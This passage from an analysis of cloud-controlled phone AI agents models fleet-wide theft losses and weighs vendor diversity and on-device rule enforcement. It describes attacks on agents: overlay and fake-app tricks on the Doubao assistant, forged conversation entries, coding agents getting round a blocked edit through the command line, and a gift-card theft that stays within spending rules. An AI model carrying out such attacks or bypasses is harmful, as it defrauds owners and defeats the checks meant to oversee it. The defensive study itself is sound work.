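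Attackers who can choose their targets may also later decide to attack everyone. The backdoor in M.E.Doc collected each company's official registration number, so its operators knew which companies they had reached and could have spied on a chosen few. They had that access for more than ten weeks before they used it to destroy data indiscriminately. If a phone agent's vendor found someone spying on fifty phones, it could not assume that the rest of the fleet was safe.

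## What determines the size of the loss

An intruder who wants to steal money through a phone agent has to reach many phones and steal from them before the vendor stops the attack. A short formula combines these steps for any control route. It can show which protections would reduce the loss most, but it can't predict the loss from a real attack because nobody has published most of its inputs.

### A simple model

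The intruder can reach a share *a* of the fleet's *N* phones, so the attack can reach at most *aN* phones. Time also limits the attack, because an intruder who commands *r* phones a minute for *T* minutes can reach only *rT* phones. The number of phones reached is the smaller of these two limits, *n* = min(*aN*, *rT*). The stopping time *T* runs from the first harmful action until the intruder can reach no more phones.

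The loss is *L* = *nqv*, where *n* is the number of phones, *q* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *v* is the average loss from each success. The intruder makes one attempt per phone. All six values in the table are assumptions, and the last column gives the nearest evidence for each.

| Input | Meaning | Assumed value | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Phones in the fleet | 5 million | None. No vendor seems to have published a count. |
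| *a* | Share of them the intruder can reach | 0.6 | None. Some phones will be switched off or offline. |
| *r* | Phones commanded per minute | 50,000 | About 440 devices a minute at Stryker and 109,000 in the CrowdStrike outage |
| *T* | Stopping time in minutes | 180 | The three-hour attack on Stryker |
| *q* | Share of attempts that succeed | 0.2 | None. It depends on the user's apps and on what they check before a payment. |
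| *v* | Loss per success | $50 | None. The thief would choose the amount. |

With these values, *aN* is 3 million and *rT* is 9 million. The intruder therefore reaches all 3 million available phones within an hour. A fifth of the attempts succeed, resulting in 600,000 thefts and a loss of $30 million.

Stopping the attack after 90 minutes instead of three hours would not reduce the loss, because the intruder would have finished by then. Stopping it after 30 minutes would halve the loss. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file, which would have been too slow here.

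If a cap limited sensitive actions, such as payments, to 2,000 a minute across the whole fleet, the intruder could make only 360,000 attempts in three hours, and the loss would fall to $3.6 million. A quick response would also become worthwhile again, because the intruder would need 25 hours to reach all 3 million phones, and each hour the vendor cut from the attack would save $1.2 million.

The cap also has to be high enough to allow legitimate payments. If each of the 5 million owners paid for something through the agent every five days, they would make about 700 payments a minute on average, and more at busy times. If they did so every day, they would average about 3,500 a minute, and the cap would block many of them.

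Checks on the phone could instead make each attempt less likely to succeed. If they cut *q* from 0.2 to 0.01, the intruder would still reach 3 million phones but complete only 30,000 thefts, for a loss of $1.5 million. With both the cap and the checks, the loss would be $180,000. The two reductions multiply because the cap limits the number of attempts and the checks lower the share that succeed. If the intruder could turn both off from the same server, the loss would again be $30 million.

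The cap of 2,000 actions a minute would not stop a patient thief. Someone who tried to rob 1,000 phones a day would stay far below it and would have taken $900,000 after 90 days. The checks would still reduce that total to $45,000.

### The least certain inputs

An intruder would reach fewer phones if the vendor's cloud could steer only tasks that owners had started. If each owner started one task a day at a random time, one in eight would start one during a three-hour attack. The intruder would then reach 625,000 phones and steal about $6 million. At five tasks a day, the intruder would reach about 2.4 million phones, so this protection weakens as people use their agents more.

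The $50 covers only stolen money. A saboteur who disabled phones could cause a larger loss than a thief. Layton, in an article for the website ProMarket, cites an insurer's estimate that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Divided among all 8.5 million machines that crashed, that is about $635 each, and the average would be higher if it included other owners' losses. Those machines were mostly work computers, some at airlines and hospitals, and a disabled private phone would usually cost less. But even at $100 each, disabling 3 million phones would cause a loss of $300 million, ten times the theft in the example.

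The model also leaves out harm that has no obvious dollar value, such as the theft of private messages. For this reason, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, object in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* to adding every kind of harm into one total. They adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans. For each kind of harm separately, they multiply the chance that an agent causes it by its severity and by how far it reaches. The dollar figures here should therefore be read only as estimates of stolen money, and the harm from spying on private messages would need a separate estimate.

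### Many separate faults and one common cause

The model covers only what happens after an attack begins. Comparing ways of organising a fleet also requires knowing how often attacks happen and whether they hit phones separately or together.

Suppose each of the 5 million phones has a 0.001 chance of being compromised in a year. If the phones fail independently, as they roughly would if criminals had to infect them one by one, an average of 5,000 would be compromised each year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of phones and *p* is each phone's chance of compromise. Here it is about 71 phones. In about 19 years out of 20, the total would be within about 140 of the average.

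Now assume that the only danger is a fault at the vendor, which also has a 0.001 chance of happening in a year but compromises every phone when it does. The average is still 5,000 phones a year, but the standard deviation is now *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 158,000. No year is close to the average, because either no phones are compromised, as in 999 years out of 1,000, or all 5 million are.

At $50 a phone, the expected cost is $250,000 a year in both cases, but a vendor exposed to the common cause would need $250 million in the year it occurred.

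The difference grows with the fleet. If the fleet becomes four times as big, the standard deviation doubles when phones fail independently but quadruples when they fail together. Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version of this, in which each agent's harm is the sum of a shared shock and its own separate error. As the fleet grows, the separate errors average out, but the shared shock does not.

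The measure of risk used here is expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst outcomes. With the figures used here, the worst 1% of years would average about 5,200 compromised phones if the phones failed independently. With a single common cause, every phone would be compromised in one in ten of those years, so they would average 500,000 phones, which is a tenth of the fleet. The proportion would be the same for a fleet of any size.

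Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and their numbers illustrative. The theorem follows from the assumption that a shared shock exists, and it doesn't help estimate how likely one is.

If an attack on a fleet takes time, detection can reduce the loss, because noticing the theft on the first thousand phones could save the rest. In the example, the vendor has less than an hour to notice it without the cap and 25 hours with it. They are therefore too pessimistic about fleets when they conclude that detection cannot reduce the part of the risk that is both shared and irreversible, though they are right about a single phone, where noticing the harm can't undo it.

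### Splitting the fleet among five vendors

Suppose five vendors each serve a million of the phones, and each has a 0.001 yearly chance of a fault that compromises its whole fleet. If the vendors share nothing that could cause a common fault, the average yearly loss is still 5,000 phones, but the standard deviation falls from 158,000 with a single vendor to about 71,000. The five vendors would almost never all fail in the same year.

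The vendors can lose much of this benefit by sharing a component, such as a model or a code library. Suppose half of each vendor's risk comes from a fault in the shared component, which would hit all five at once. The table compares the results.

| Arrangement | Average phones per year | Standard deviation | Yearly chance of losing at least a million phones | Yearly chance of losing all 5 million |
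|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones fail independently | 5,000 | 71 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One vendor | 5,000 | 158,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five vendors that share nothing | 5,000 | 71,000 | 1 in 200 | Practically zero |
| Five vendors with half their risk shared | 5,000 | 122,000 | About 1 in 330 | 1 in 2,000 |

Five separate vendors suffer a large compromise five times as often as one vendor does, but each compromise is a fifth of the size. The average loss is therefore the same, but people who fear a disaster too big for banks and phone makers to handle should prefer five vendors, provided that the vendors really are separate. Nagaraj and Lee add that dividing a fleet limits an attack that begins in one place, but not one that enters every part at once.

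An attacker could compromise several vendors at once through a library they all use. The poisoned version of Axios that ran in OpenAI's signing workflow was available to any company that used the library. Vendors that install new versions on different days would be less likely to be compromised at the same time.

Many vendors are also likely to share a model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, and warns that a flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on it. A better model doesn't necessarily remove this risk. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that people can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives, because they all make the same errors.

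Even if vendors use different models, those models may make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time.

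Models from the same company agreed only about two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies on the two sets of questions, after allowing for accuracy and, on one set, for features such as size and design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A phone maker that chose two suppliers for safety might not find out that their models were nearly identical.

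These results concern exam questions and job applications, so they are more relevant to shared mistakes than to intrusions. Two models might press the same wrong button on a redesigned page even if their vendors use separate servers, staff and keys. An intruder who broke into one vendor would still have to break into the other.

Five equal vendors may also be more than the market will support. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about 10% of its machines to any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three. Geer (2024) wrote in *It Is Time to Act* that markets for widely used products tend to settle on three general suppliers. With three equal vendors, a single fault could still compromise about 1.7 million of the 5 million phones.

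### The argument over software monoculture

Security specialists have argued about this since Microsoft dominated personal computing. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited a figure of 94% for Windows' share of operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002, and argued that this amounted to a monoculture, like a field planted with one crop. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, could spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same flaws.

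The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" distinguishes between redundancy and diversity. A company with a spare computer can carry on when the first one breaks by chance, but if both have the same flaw, one attack can disable both. Only a different kind of computer helps against such an attack. The paper suggests that no operating system should have more than half of the installed base in government or in any critical industry.

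The trade association that published the report had warned about Microsoft during the American antitrust case against the company, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer was less certain in a later article for ACM Queue, where he called whether identical computers help or harm security a "head-scratching" question.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in an earlier report he had helped write. He pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and antivirus software. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

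Differences between devices offer less protection against an intruder at a phone-agent vendor than against a computer worm. A worm has to break into each new computer, and small differences between computers can stop it. An intruder at the vendor sends commands over a connection that every phone already accepts. Differences in the apps and permissions on each phone would still lower the share of thefts that succeed.

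Schneier's second objection was that running two systems costs more, because an organisation needs people who understand both. He also argued that one system run by experts can be safer than two run by less skilled staff. David Aucsmith makes the same point about cost in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He writes that airlines prefer to fly few types of aircraft because it saves money on purchases and maintenance, even though one design defect could ground the whole fleet.

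A phone agent's vendor would save money by running everything on one system, but its users and their banks might bear much of the loss from an attack. The vendor may therefore separate its systems less than its users would want. An airline that saves money by flying one type of plane, by contrast, bears much of the loss itself if its planes can't fly. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents today are normally built on the same model, partly because making them different takes resources and maintaining one kind is more convenient.

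Schneier argued that two systems are little better than one, and that a network with several kinds of system is open to attacks on any of them. The five-vendor example supports him on how often attacks happen, but not on the worst case, because splitting a fleet evenly between two separate vendors halves the number of phones that one fault can reach.

### Whether a large vendor defends better

A large vendor can afford better security staff, and it sees more attacks to learn from. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) acknowledge these advantages in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*. They note that email providers with many users are better at recognising spam, and that smaller financial firms suffer larger direct losses from security incidents, possibly because they spend less on protection.

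Using the same software on every phone should help most against ordinary mistakes. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to give its desktop computers nearly identical software. The experts concluded that this would help against attacks on badly chosen settings, because specialists could prepare one safe configuration for everybody. But it would make attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging, because every computer would have the same flaws.

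Size alone does not prevent such mistakes, as the unsafe settings in OpenAI's signing workflow showed.

To counter software flaws, the workshop proposed automatically varying each copy, for example by arranging its memory differently, so that an attack designed for one copy would crash another. This would not stop an intruder who sends valid commands through the vendor's own service. The workshop's report also notes that nobody had yet connected hundreds of thousands or millions of simple terminals to a few data centres, so little was known about the risks. A phone whose taps all come from the cloud is rather like such a terminal.

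Large vendors also attract more attacks. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, calls the extra danger of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue that repeated attacks can wear away a large company's advantage. Suppose a small vendor faces ten serious attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success. Its chance of at least one break-in that year is about 10%. If a large vendor has better defenses that cut the chance per attack to 0.1%, but it faces 200 attacks a year, its chance of at least one break-in is about 18%.

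These figures are invented, and the result could easily go the other way. Smaller vendors may also spend too little on security. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) built an economic model of companies that hold financial clients' money and data, in which competition lowers both fees and security spending. The competing companies can end up more vulnerable than a single company would be, though clients still prefer to have several.

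A large vendor could lose fewer phones on average than several smaller ones but more in a bad year. Suppose a large vendor runs 5 million phones and has a 0.0005 chance of failing each year, while five smaller vendors run 1 million phones each and each have a 0.002 chance. The large vendor would lose an average of 2,500 phones a year, and the smaller ones would lose 10,000 between them. But a single failure at the large vendor could lose 5 million phones, compared with 1 million at a smaller one.

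The case for splitting the fleet among vendors is therefore reasonable, but it depends on facts that outsiders can't yet check, such as which components the vendors share and how well each defends itself. The case for caps and checks is stronger because they reduce both the average loss and the worst loss, however many vendors there are.

### The power to update phones already exists

Google, Apple and the phone makers could send software to an enormous number of phones before agents existed, and they still can. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to worry about an agent on a few million of them. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues would not have found the companies' power reassuring, since they wrote that their warning applied to any company as dominant as Microsoft.

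Google could already replace the whole operating system on a Pixel, so its agent doesn't let it reach more Pixels or do anything to them that a malicious system update couldn't. An intruder who controlled only the agent's cloud service would have less power than one who had the system update key.

On a Pixel, the agent mainly gives the attacker more speed and convenience. Someone has to build and sign a system update, and each phone has to download it and usually restart, while a live command takes effect in seconds. The difference is smaller for settings files, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

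An attacker with a malicious update would also have to write software that could navigate each shopping or banking app, and rewrite it whenever an app changed. That difficulty may be one reason Keenadu's operators seem to have settled mainly for advertising fraud. The agent can already navigate these apps from a plain instruction.

The agent also puts control of the phone on servers that are harder to guard than a signing key. A company needs its signing key only to sign releases, but the servers that choose an agent's taps have to be online all day. Staff need access to maintain them, and each person with access adds another account that an intruder could steal.

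The objection is weakest for companies that could not control people's phones before. Android would normally restrict what ByteDance's apps could do on the Doubao phone, but the agent lets ByteDance's servers operate other companies' apps. A start-up whose agent uses the accessibility service could gain similar power.

Owners of these phones already had to trust the companies that update their operating systems, and now they also have to trust the agent's vendor. The leak of Samsung's and LG's platform keys is some reason to be cautious about adding another company.

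## Rules enforced on the phone itself

With on-device policy enforcement, the phone checks each of the agent's actions against fixed rules and allows or refuses it, whatever instructions the cloud sends. Android already limits company administrators in this way, which probably protected some employees' phones at Stryker. Similar limits on a phone agent's vendor would also apply to anyone who broke into the vendor's systems.

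### What the check needs

In computer security, a reference monitor is a check that meets three requirements. Every action must pass through it, the software it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for experts to examine fully. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this standard, taken from earlier work by Anderson, to agents that write and run code, and conclude that rules written into a model's instructions meet none of the three requirements.

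A phone agent's instructions might tell the model to stop before paying. But the model can ignore this instruction, an intruder at the vendor can delete it, and nobody can tell from reading it how the model will behave on every screen. Code on the phone that blocks payments avoids these weaknesses, as long as it covers every way to pay and the vendor can't replace it.

It is difficult for a phone to check every way an agent can pay. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that each tool had its own access checks. If the file-editing tool blocked a change to a file, the agent could make it through the command line instead. Similarly, a phone that checked only taps would miss payments made through functions that an app lets the agent call. No check on the phone can stop an order sent directly from the vendor's servers to a taxi company's.

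The monitor also has to keep its own records. When Li and colleagues put a forged entry into a saved conversation, all three agents loaded it as a message from the user. An intruder who could do the same on a phone could forge a request from the phone's owner and then carry it out.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) gives some idea of what "small enough" might mean. The paper studies a new security feature of Arm's chip designs. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, has about 300,000 lines of code. With the new feature, a component of about 27,000 lines keeps the machines' memory separate instead. A team of experts could closely examine 27,000 lines, but not the billions of parameters in a language model. A second model that approves taps is therefore not a reference monitor, though it may still catch some mistakes.

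### Two commands from a compromised backend

Suppose a phone's owner asks the agent to order the usual groceries, and the cloud sends a command to tap the "Pay" button. The enforcer, the software on the phone that applies the rules, would check this command before carrying it out.

The enforcer would first check where the action came from by looking in its own records for a request from the owner that is still in progress. Then it should identify the app by its maker's certificate, because anyone can copy a name and an icon. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a fake copy of WeChat on a phone with the Doubao assistant, and the assistant opened the fake when they asked for WeChat.

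The enforcer would next have to recognise that the tap is a payment, find the amount, and compare it with the owner's limits. If the rules require it, the phone would ask the owner to confirm. The enforcer would then allow or refuse the tap and record the result in a log that the agent can't edit. The log wouldn't stop a theft, but it would later help the owner and the bank work out which payments were fraudulent.

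A short policy for this phone might have four rules:

- The agent may operate the taxi app and the grocery app, and no others.
- It may spend up to $40 at a time, and the owner must confirm each payment.
- It may not change security settings, install apps or enter passwords.
- It may spend no more than $60 a day.

Suppose an intruder controls the vendor's model servers and tells the phone to open Settings and turn off the screen lock. The enforcer blocks this because Settings is not one of the two permitted apps. Even if the owner had added Settings to the list so that the agent could change the ringtone, the third rule would still prevent the agent from turning off the lock.

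The intruder then waits until the owner asks for groceries, which usually cost about $25. The agent puts the usual items in the basket, adds a $12 gift card, and has the shop send the card to the intruder's email address. The owner did ask for groceries, the app is on the list, and the $37 total is below both spending limits. When the phone asks the owner to approve a $37 payment to the grocery shop, the amount looks like the bill for a slightly expensive week, and the owner agrees.

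The policy still reduced the damage, since the intruder got $12 instead of emptying a bank account. But the same theft on 100,000 phones would bring in $1.2 million without breaking a rule on any of them. Each phone has a record of only its own payments, so a cap on the whole fleet's payments has to be enforced somewhere else. Rules on the phone reduce losses by blocking some attempts, but a thief who knows the rules can choose a theft they allow.

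### Google's safeguards

*Android’s Agentic Future*, from Google, describes several limits on Gemini's app automation but does not state which ones Android enforces and which depend on the Gemini app or its servers. An intruder in Gemini's cloud could not bypass a limit enforced by Android but might be able to bypass the others. The table shows where each limit is most likely enforced, based partly on Google's developer guide to Computer Control.

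| Safeguard | What probably enforces it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini can use only the apps the user allows. | Android | Android asks for the user's consent and limits each session to the apps named at the start. |
| A task starts only when the user asks for it. | Unclear | Someone must have unlocked the phone, but that doesn't prove they asked for the task. |
| The user confirms purchases. | The Gemini app or its model | Google's guide describes no step at which Android recognises a payment. |
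| A notification that the user can't dismiss shows that Gemini is working. | Unclear | Either Android or the Gemini app could display it. |
| A history shows which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. | Android, once Google releases it | The history will be part of Android's Privacy Dashboard. |

The limit on apps is the best protection of the five against an intruder in the cloud. It would keep the intruder out of a banking app that the owner had never let Gemini use, but not out of a shopping app that the owner had allowed. Google also plans to let users turn automation on for specific apps in their phone's settings.

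Google writes that Gemini is "designed to require" confirmation for purchases, but this doesn't establish that Android would block a payment without it. If the rule is an instruction to the model, an intruder who chooses the taps can ignore it. If code in the Gemini app on the phone enforces the rule, it would still apply after an intrusion into the cloud, but a malicious update to the app could remove it.

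Google could settle this by publishing where the check runs. It says key parts of its AI security architecture are open source and audited by outside experts, but it doesn't list the purchase check among those parts. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* likewise finds it unclear which features each of Google's protections covers.

The planned history would help an owner notice that Gemini had used an app on a day when they hadn't asked for anything. As Google describes it, the history lists apps but not individual actions, so the gift card would look like ordinary use of the grocery app. It also goes back only a day, so an owner who checked it once a week would miss most of the agent's activity.

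None of these limits applies to an agent from another company that uses the accessibility service. However, Privacy Guides reports that Android's Advanced Protection mode now removes accessibility permissions from any app not labeled as an accessibility tool. An agent without that label would stop working altogether, which protects the phone but doesn't help someone who wants an agent with limits.

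### The rules on the Doubao phones

ByteDance's assistant also had limits before the second Doubao phone. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it refused to transfer money, delete email, or operate certain banking and messaging apps. They examined the assistant from the outside, so their tests don't show whether these limits were enforced on the phone or on ByteDance's servers.

Zou and colleagues also list the assistant's permissions, including those that let it read the screen. The component that performs the taps has READ_FRAME_BUFFER and CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT as well as INJECT_EVENTS. CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT should let software capture even screens that an app has marked as protected, but the assistant's screenshots of those screens failed. ByteDance may therefore have programmed the assistant to respect the mark, in which case a software update could remove that restriction.

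The second phone came with a protocol called SAEP that lets an app's maker declare whether an AI may operate the app's screens. ByteDance introduced it after WeChat, Alibaba's apps and several banks blocked the first phone's assistant. According to DoNews, the assistant needs permission from both the user and the app's maker. During a 30-day notice period, it would in principle operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps, and outside apps whose makers had explicitly agreed.

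This could protect people who never look at their settings or would allow screen operation without thinking, because a bank that refuses it does so for all its customers. The protection depends partly on how ByteDance treats apps whose makers have declared nothing by the end of the notice period, which DoNews does not explain. An intruder could reach few outside apps if ByteDance treats silence as refusal, but most of them if it treats silence as consent.

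The protection these declarations give also depends on where the assistant checks them. If the phone's operating system reads them and blocks the taps, an intruder in ByteDance's cloud could not get past a bank's refusal. But the intruder could ignore the refusal if ByteDance's servers read the declarations and decide which apps to operate. DoNews's account doesn't make clear which of these happens.

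The second phone also has a fingerprint key on its side, which the owner presses to summon the assistant and to confirm their identity for payments and other sensitive actions. An intruder in the cloud can't supply a fingerprint, so this is better than a confirmation button on the screen, which the agent might be able to tap. But a fingerprint proves only who touched the key, and the owner may have misunderstood what they were approving.

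### Three research designs

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of Android, also called AOHP, that hides private data from the agent. It replaces a card number, for example, with a placeholder that reveals only that it stands for a payment card. To pay, the agent passes the placeholder to a trusted part of the system, which checks the rules, asks the owner if necessary, and fills in the real number.

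An intruder at the vendor would therefore not learn the card number from the agent. Rules about taps can't protect the number this way, because the intruder can read whatever is on the screen without making the phone do anything forbidden. The phone has to hide the data before uploading a screenshot, since no rule on the phone can control what happens to the data afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues tested the protections on a payment app they had built for the purpose. AOHP passed all five checks. It hid account details, allowed ordinary actions, required consent for sensitive ones, refused requests its rules did not cover, and removed private details from transaction notifications. But the researchers had labelled the app's sensitive fields themselves, and ordinary apps have no such labels. For those apps, AOHP relies on guesswork to identify sensitive fields, and the tests didn't measure how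 accurate that is.

They also tested an agent on 30 tasks they devised in real apps. It completed 20 in full on AOHP and 13 on ordinary Android. The improvement came from features that help agents work, such as better access to notifications and files, so it isn't evidence about security. But it suggests that a phone maker could add protections like these without making the agent less useful.

Zou and colleagues' own design, Aura, doesn't read the screen. A system agent plans the task and sends structured requests to separate agents inside the apps, all through a monitor called the Agent Kernel. The task pauses at each critical operation; these include payments, reading contacts, installing software and sending data to outside servers. The Agent Kernel then compares the operation with the permissions registered for that agent. If the operation would use data from a web page or another app,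 the phone asks the user to approve it.

The Agent Kernel relies on a protected part of the phone's processor. The phone checks the Agent Kernel's signature each time it starts, and if the check fails, no agent can run. The design thus aims to meet the first two requirements of a reference monitor. It meets the third less well, because it also uses a language model to judge whether some operations match the user's request.

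In tests on 80 tasks from an existing benchmark, Aura carried out 2 of 45 harmful tasks, while the two versions of the Doubao assistant carried out 19 and 18. Aura also completed 33 of 35 harmless tasks, compared with 26 and 27 for Doubao. Aura took just over a minute on average, and Doubao took more than seven.

However, this comparison is biased in Aura's favor. Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock versions of the apps' functions, while the Doubao assistant had to navigate screens. Aura also used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the Agent Kernel. Because there were only 45 harmful tasks, Aura's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

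The harmful tasks also did not simulate a fleet compromise, in which an intruder at the vendor would choose the agent's actions. Ten hid malicious instructions in something the agent would read, and Doubao resisted all ten. The other 35 tested whether the agent would do things such as leak private information or endorse offensive posts. Aura's main advantage against a fleet compromise therefore remains untested.

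Zou and colleagues also propose an optional faster mode. Once an operation has passed the full check, later operations of the same type go ahead immediately while the check runs in the background. If that check fails, the phone warns the user and withdraws the permission. This may be acceptable for looking up a contact, but the warning would come too late for a payment.

AgenTEE instead runs both the agent and its model on the phone, so the cloud no longer determines each tap. It puts the agent, the model and the outside apps in separate virtual machines isolated by the processor's hardware. Each company can use remote attestation to confirm that its virtual machine is running the expected software.

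Abdollahi and colleagues found that this made the agent at most 5.15% slower. In the worst case, a typical query took 98.25 seconds instead of 93.45. The times are long because the researchers used a cheap prototype board, as no commercial hardware supports the feature yet. They measured two small models answering questions and planning trips, not operating apps.

AgenTEE mainly protects the companies' models, code and other secrets from one another and from the phone's operating system. It doesn't check whether an action is harmful. After attestation succeeds, the agent's provider sends its own code and instructions to the virtual machine, and an intruder at the provider could send harmful ones the same way. Such an isolated virtual machine might be a good place to run an enforcer, but the phone would still need the enforcer and its rules.

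### A tap has no meaning by itself

A command from the cloud may specify only a point on the screen to tap. The same point might be a photo in one app and the "Pay" button in another, so the enforcer has to identify what is there. Many apps describe their buttons in text for software that helps blind users, and the enforcer could read those descriptions. But Zhao and colleagues still have to improve AOHP's support for apps that draw their own controls or resist automation.

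The description can also be misleading. Zou and colleagues give the example of a "Continue" button that authorises a payment. They also built an app that watched for the Doubao assistant to open Gmail on its hidden display, then covered the screen with a false message about a slow network and a "Refresh" button. The assistant pressed the button, and the app redirected the tap to an action of its own. An enforcer that read only the button's text would have allowed the tap. The attack required a malicious app on the phone, so it would not work on a whole fleet by itself, but it shows that on-screen text is weak evidence of what a tap will do.

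The enforcer could treat every tap on a checkout page as a payment. That would need only simple code, but it would interrupt the user more often. Alternatively, a second model could interpret the screen. Aura's model wrongly blocked one of the 35 harmless tasks, a rate that would annoy people if it held in daily use. A second model may also be open to manipulation. Li and colleagues found that, in the coding agents, a model that approved actions received text the agent controlled.

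The rules would be easier to enforce if apps offered functions for agents to call. A request to "pay $37 to the grocery shop" includes the recipient and amount, which a tap does not. But the app's maker has to provide the function and describe it accurately. Some content may also be hidden from the enforcer. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that Aura could approve a request to post a comment without access to the comment's text, so they want each app to check its own content.

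Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from Tencent, describes an agent that is allowed to read internal data, summarise it and write a report. Together, these steps could leak company secrets. On a phone, the agent might read a bank balance and then message a friend. An enforcer that judged each action separately would miss this risk, so both AgenticOS and AOHP label private data and track where it goes.

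### What the owner approves

Asking the owner to confirm an action helps only if they read the request. Someone who gives the agent five tasks a day, each with two confirmations, would see about 300 requests a month. If nearly all are harmless, the owner will probably start approving them by habit, and a harmful one will look like the rest. Zhao and colleagues leave the problem of asking without interrupting too often to future work on AOHP. None of the three research designs includes a test of how often people approve harmful requests.

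Owners might give each question more attention if the phone asked fewer of them. The phone could ask only about unusual actions, such as paying a new recipient or spending more than the owner normally does. But it would then not ask about small payments to familiar shops, so a thief would choose those. More detailed questions would also help. If the phone had listed the items in the basket, the owner might have noticed the gift card, but the enforcer would have had to read the basket correctly.

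The owner also has to be able to trust the confirmation prompt. If the vendor's app displays it, someone who controls the app can show "Pay $5 to the taxi company" while the agent sends $500 to somebody else. If the operating system displays it, an intruder in the vendor's cloud can't change the wording, but the prompt may still be wrong if the enforcer misread the payment.

Protected hardware would be safer still. A separate part of the processor could take over the screen, display the recipient and the amount, and wait for the owner to press a physical button. It would then sign exactly what it had displayed, and the bank would pay only if the signed details matched the payment. Even an attacker who had replaced the phone's operating system couldn't show the owner one payment and make the bank carry out another. Banks and card companies would have to check the signatures, so a phone maker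 couldn't introduce this alone.

Protected hardware wouldn't have prevented the gift card theft, because the grocery shop really was charging $37. It can guarantee that the owner sees the true payment, but it can't make them check what the payment is for.

The research designs don't go this far. AgenTEE leaves the display and the owner's input to the ordinary operating system, which it assumes the owner can trust. Aura keeps its keys in protected hardware, but Zou and colleagues don't specify that the hardware also draws the confirmation. The second Doubao phone's fingerprint key would come close if each press approved one payment that protected hardware had displayed, but DoNews describes it only as a way to confirm identity. The key also summons the assistant, so an owner trying to do that might approve a payment by accident unless the phone clearly separates the two uses.

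### Who should hold the rules

All these protections fail if the agent's vendor can change the enforcer or its rules. An intruder at the vendor could then raise the payment limit from $40 to $4,000 on every phone with one edit. The AgenticOS design assumes that the rules and human approvals come from a trusted management system, but a break-in at the vendor could make that assumption false.

Aura proposes a registry, run by operating system developers, phone makers and others, that would sign a list of the maximum permissions each agent can ever have. The phone would reject any request beyond that list. An intruder who compromised an agent's vendor couldn't extend the list, but one who controlled the registry could extend the lists for many vendors' agents at once.

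Someone needs to be able to change the rules on phones already in use. Google can send phones new rules for recognising malicious apps as threats appear, according to Privacy Guides. If Google could do the same for agents, it could block a new kind of theft within hours. But an intruder could use the same route to remove limits.

A phone could reduce this danger by accepting remote changes only if they make the rules stricter. To relax a rule, the owner would have to confirm the change on the phone itself. The phone would also have to check that each change carried a valid signature. An intruder who got past that check could still disable the agent on every phone by forbidding all its actions. That would be inconvenient, but the owners could still operate their phones by hand.

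The table compares four possible holders of the rules.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phone maker | It can build the enforcer into the system and its protected hardware. | It may want to please the agent's vendor, which is often its business partner. It can also lose its keys, as Samsung and LG did. |
| Developer of the operating system | It can apply the same rules to many brands, so makers of banking apps know what to expect. | A mistake or intrusion could affect all those brands. On Android, the developer is Google, which also runs an agent. |
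| Employer | It knows which apps its staff need and can pay someone to write careful rules. | One stolen administrator account could change the rules on all its phones. It has no role on most private phones. |
| User | An intruder would have to deceive each owner separately. | Many people will keep the default settings or approve changes without reading them. |

Letting users set the rules is the most useful protection against a fleet compromise, because no single break-in can change millions of people's choices. But it works only if the defaults are safe, and someone other than the user has to choose those. The operating system's developer or the phone's maker could supply the software that enforces the rules, along with a few rules that nobody can relax, such as a ban on turning off the screen lock. Owners would choose the allowed apps and spending limits, employers could make the rules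 stricter on work phones, and the phone would always apply the strictest rule. The agent's vendor could suggest rules but not change them.

On a Galaxy or a Doubao phone, an intruder would then have to break into the agent's vendor and also defeat a system that another company controls. On a Pixel, Google has all these roles, so keeping the agent's cloud staff away from the rules would depend on how Google separates its teams and signing keys.

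## Dividing the vendor's authority

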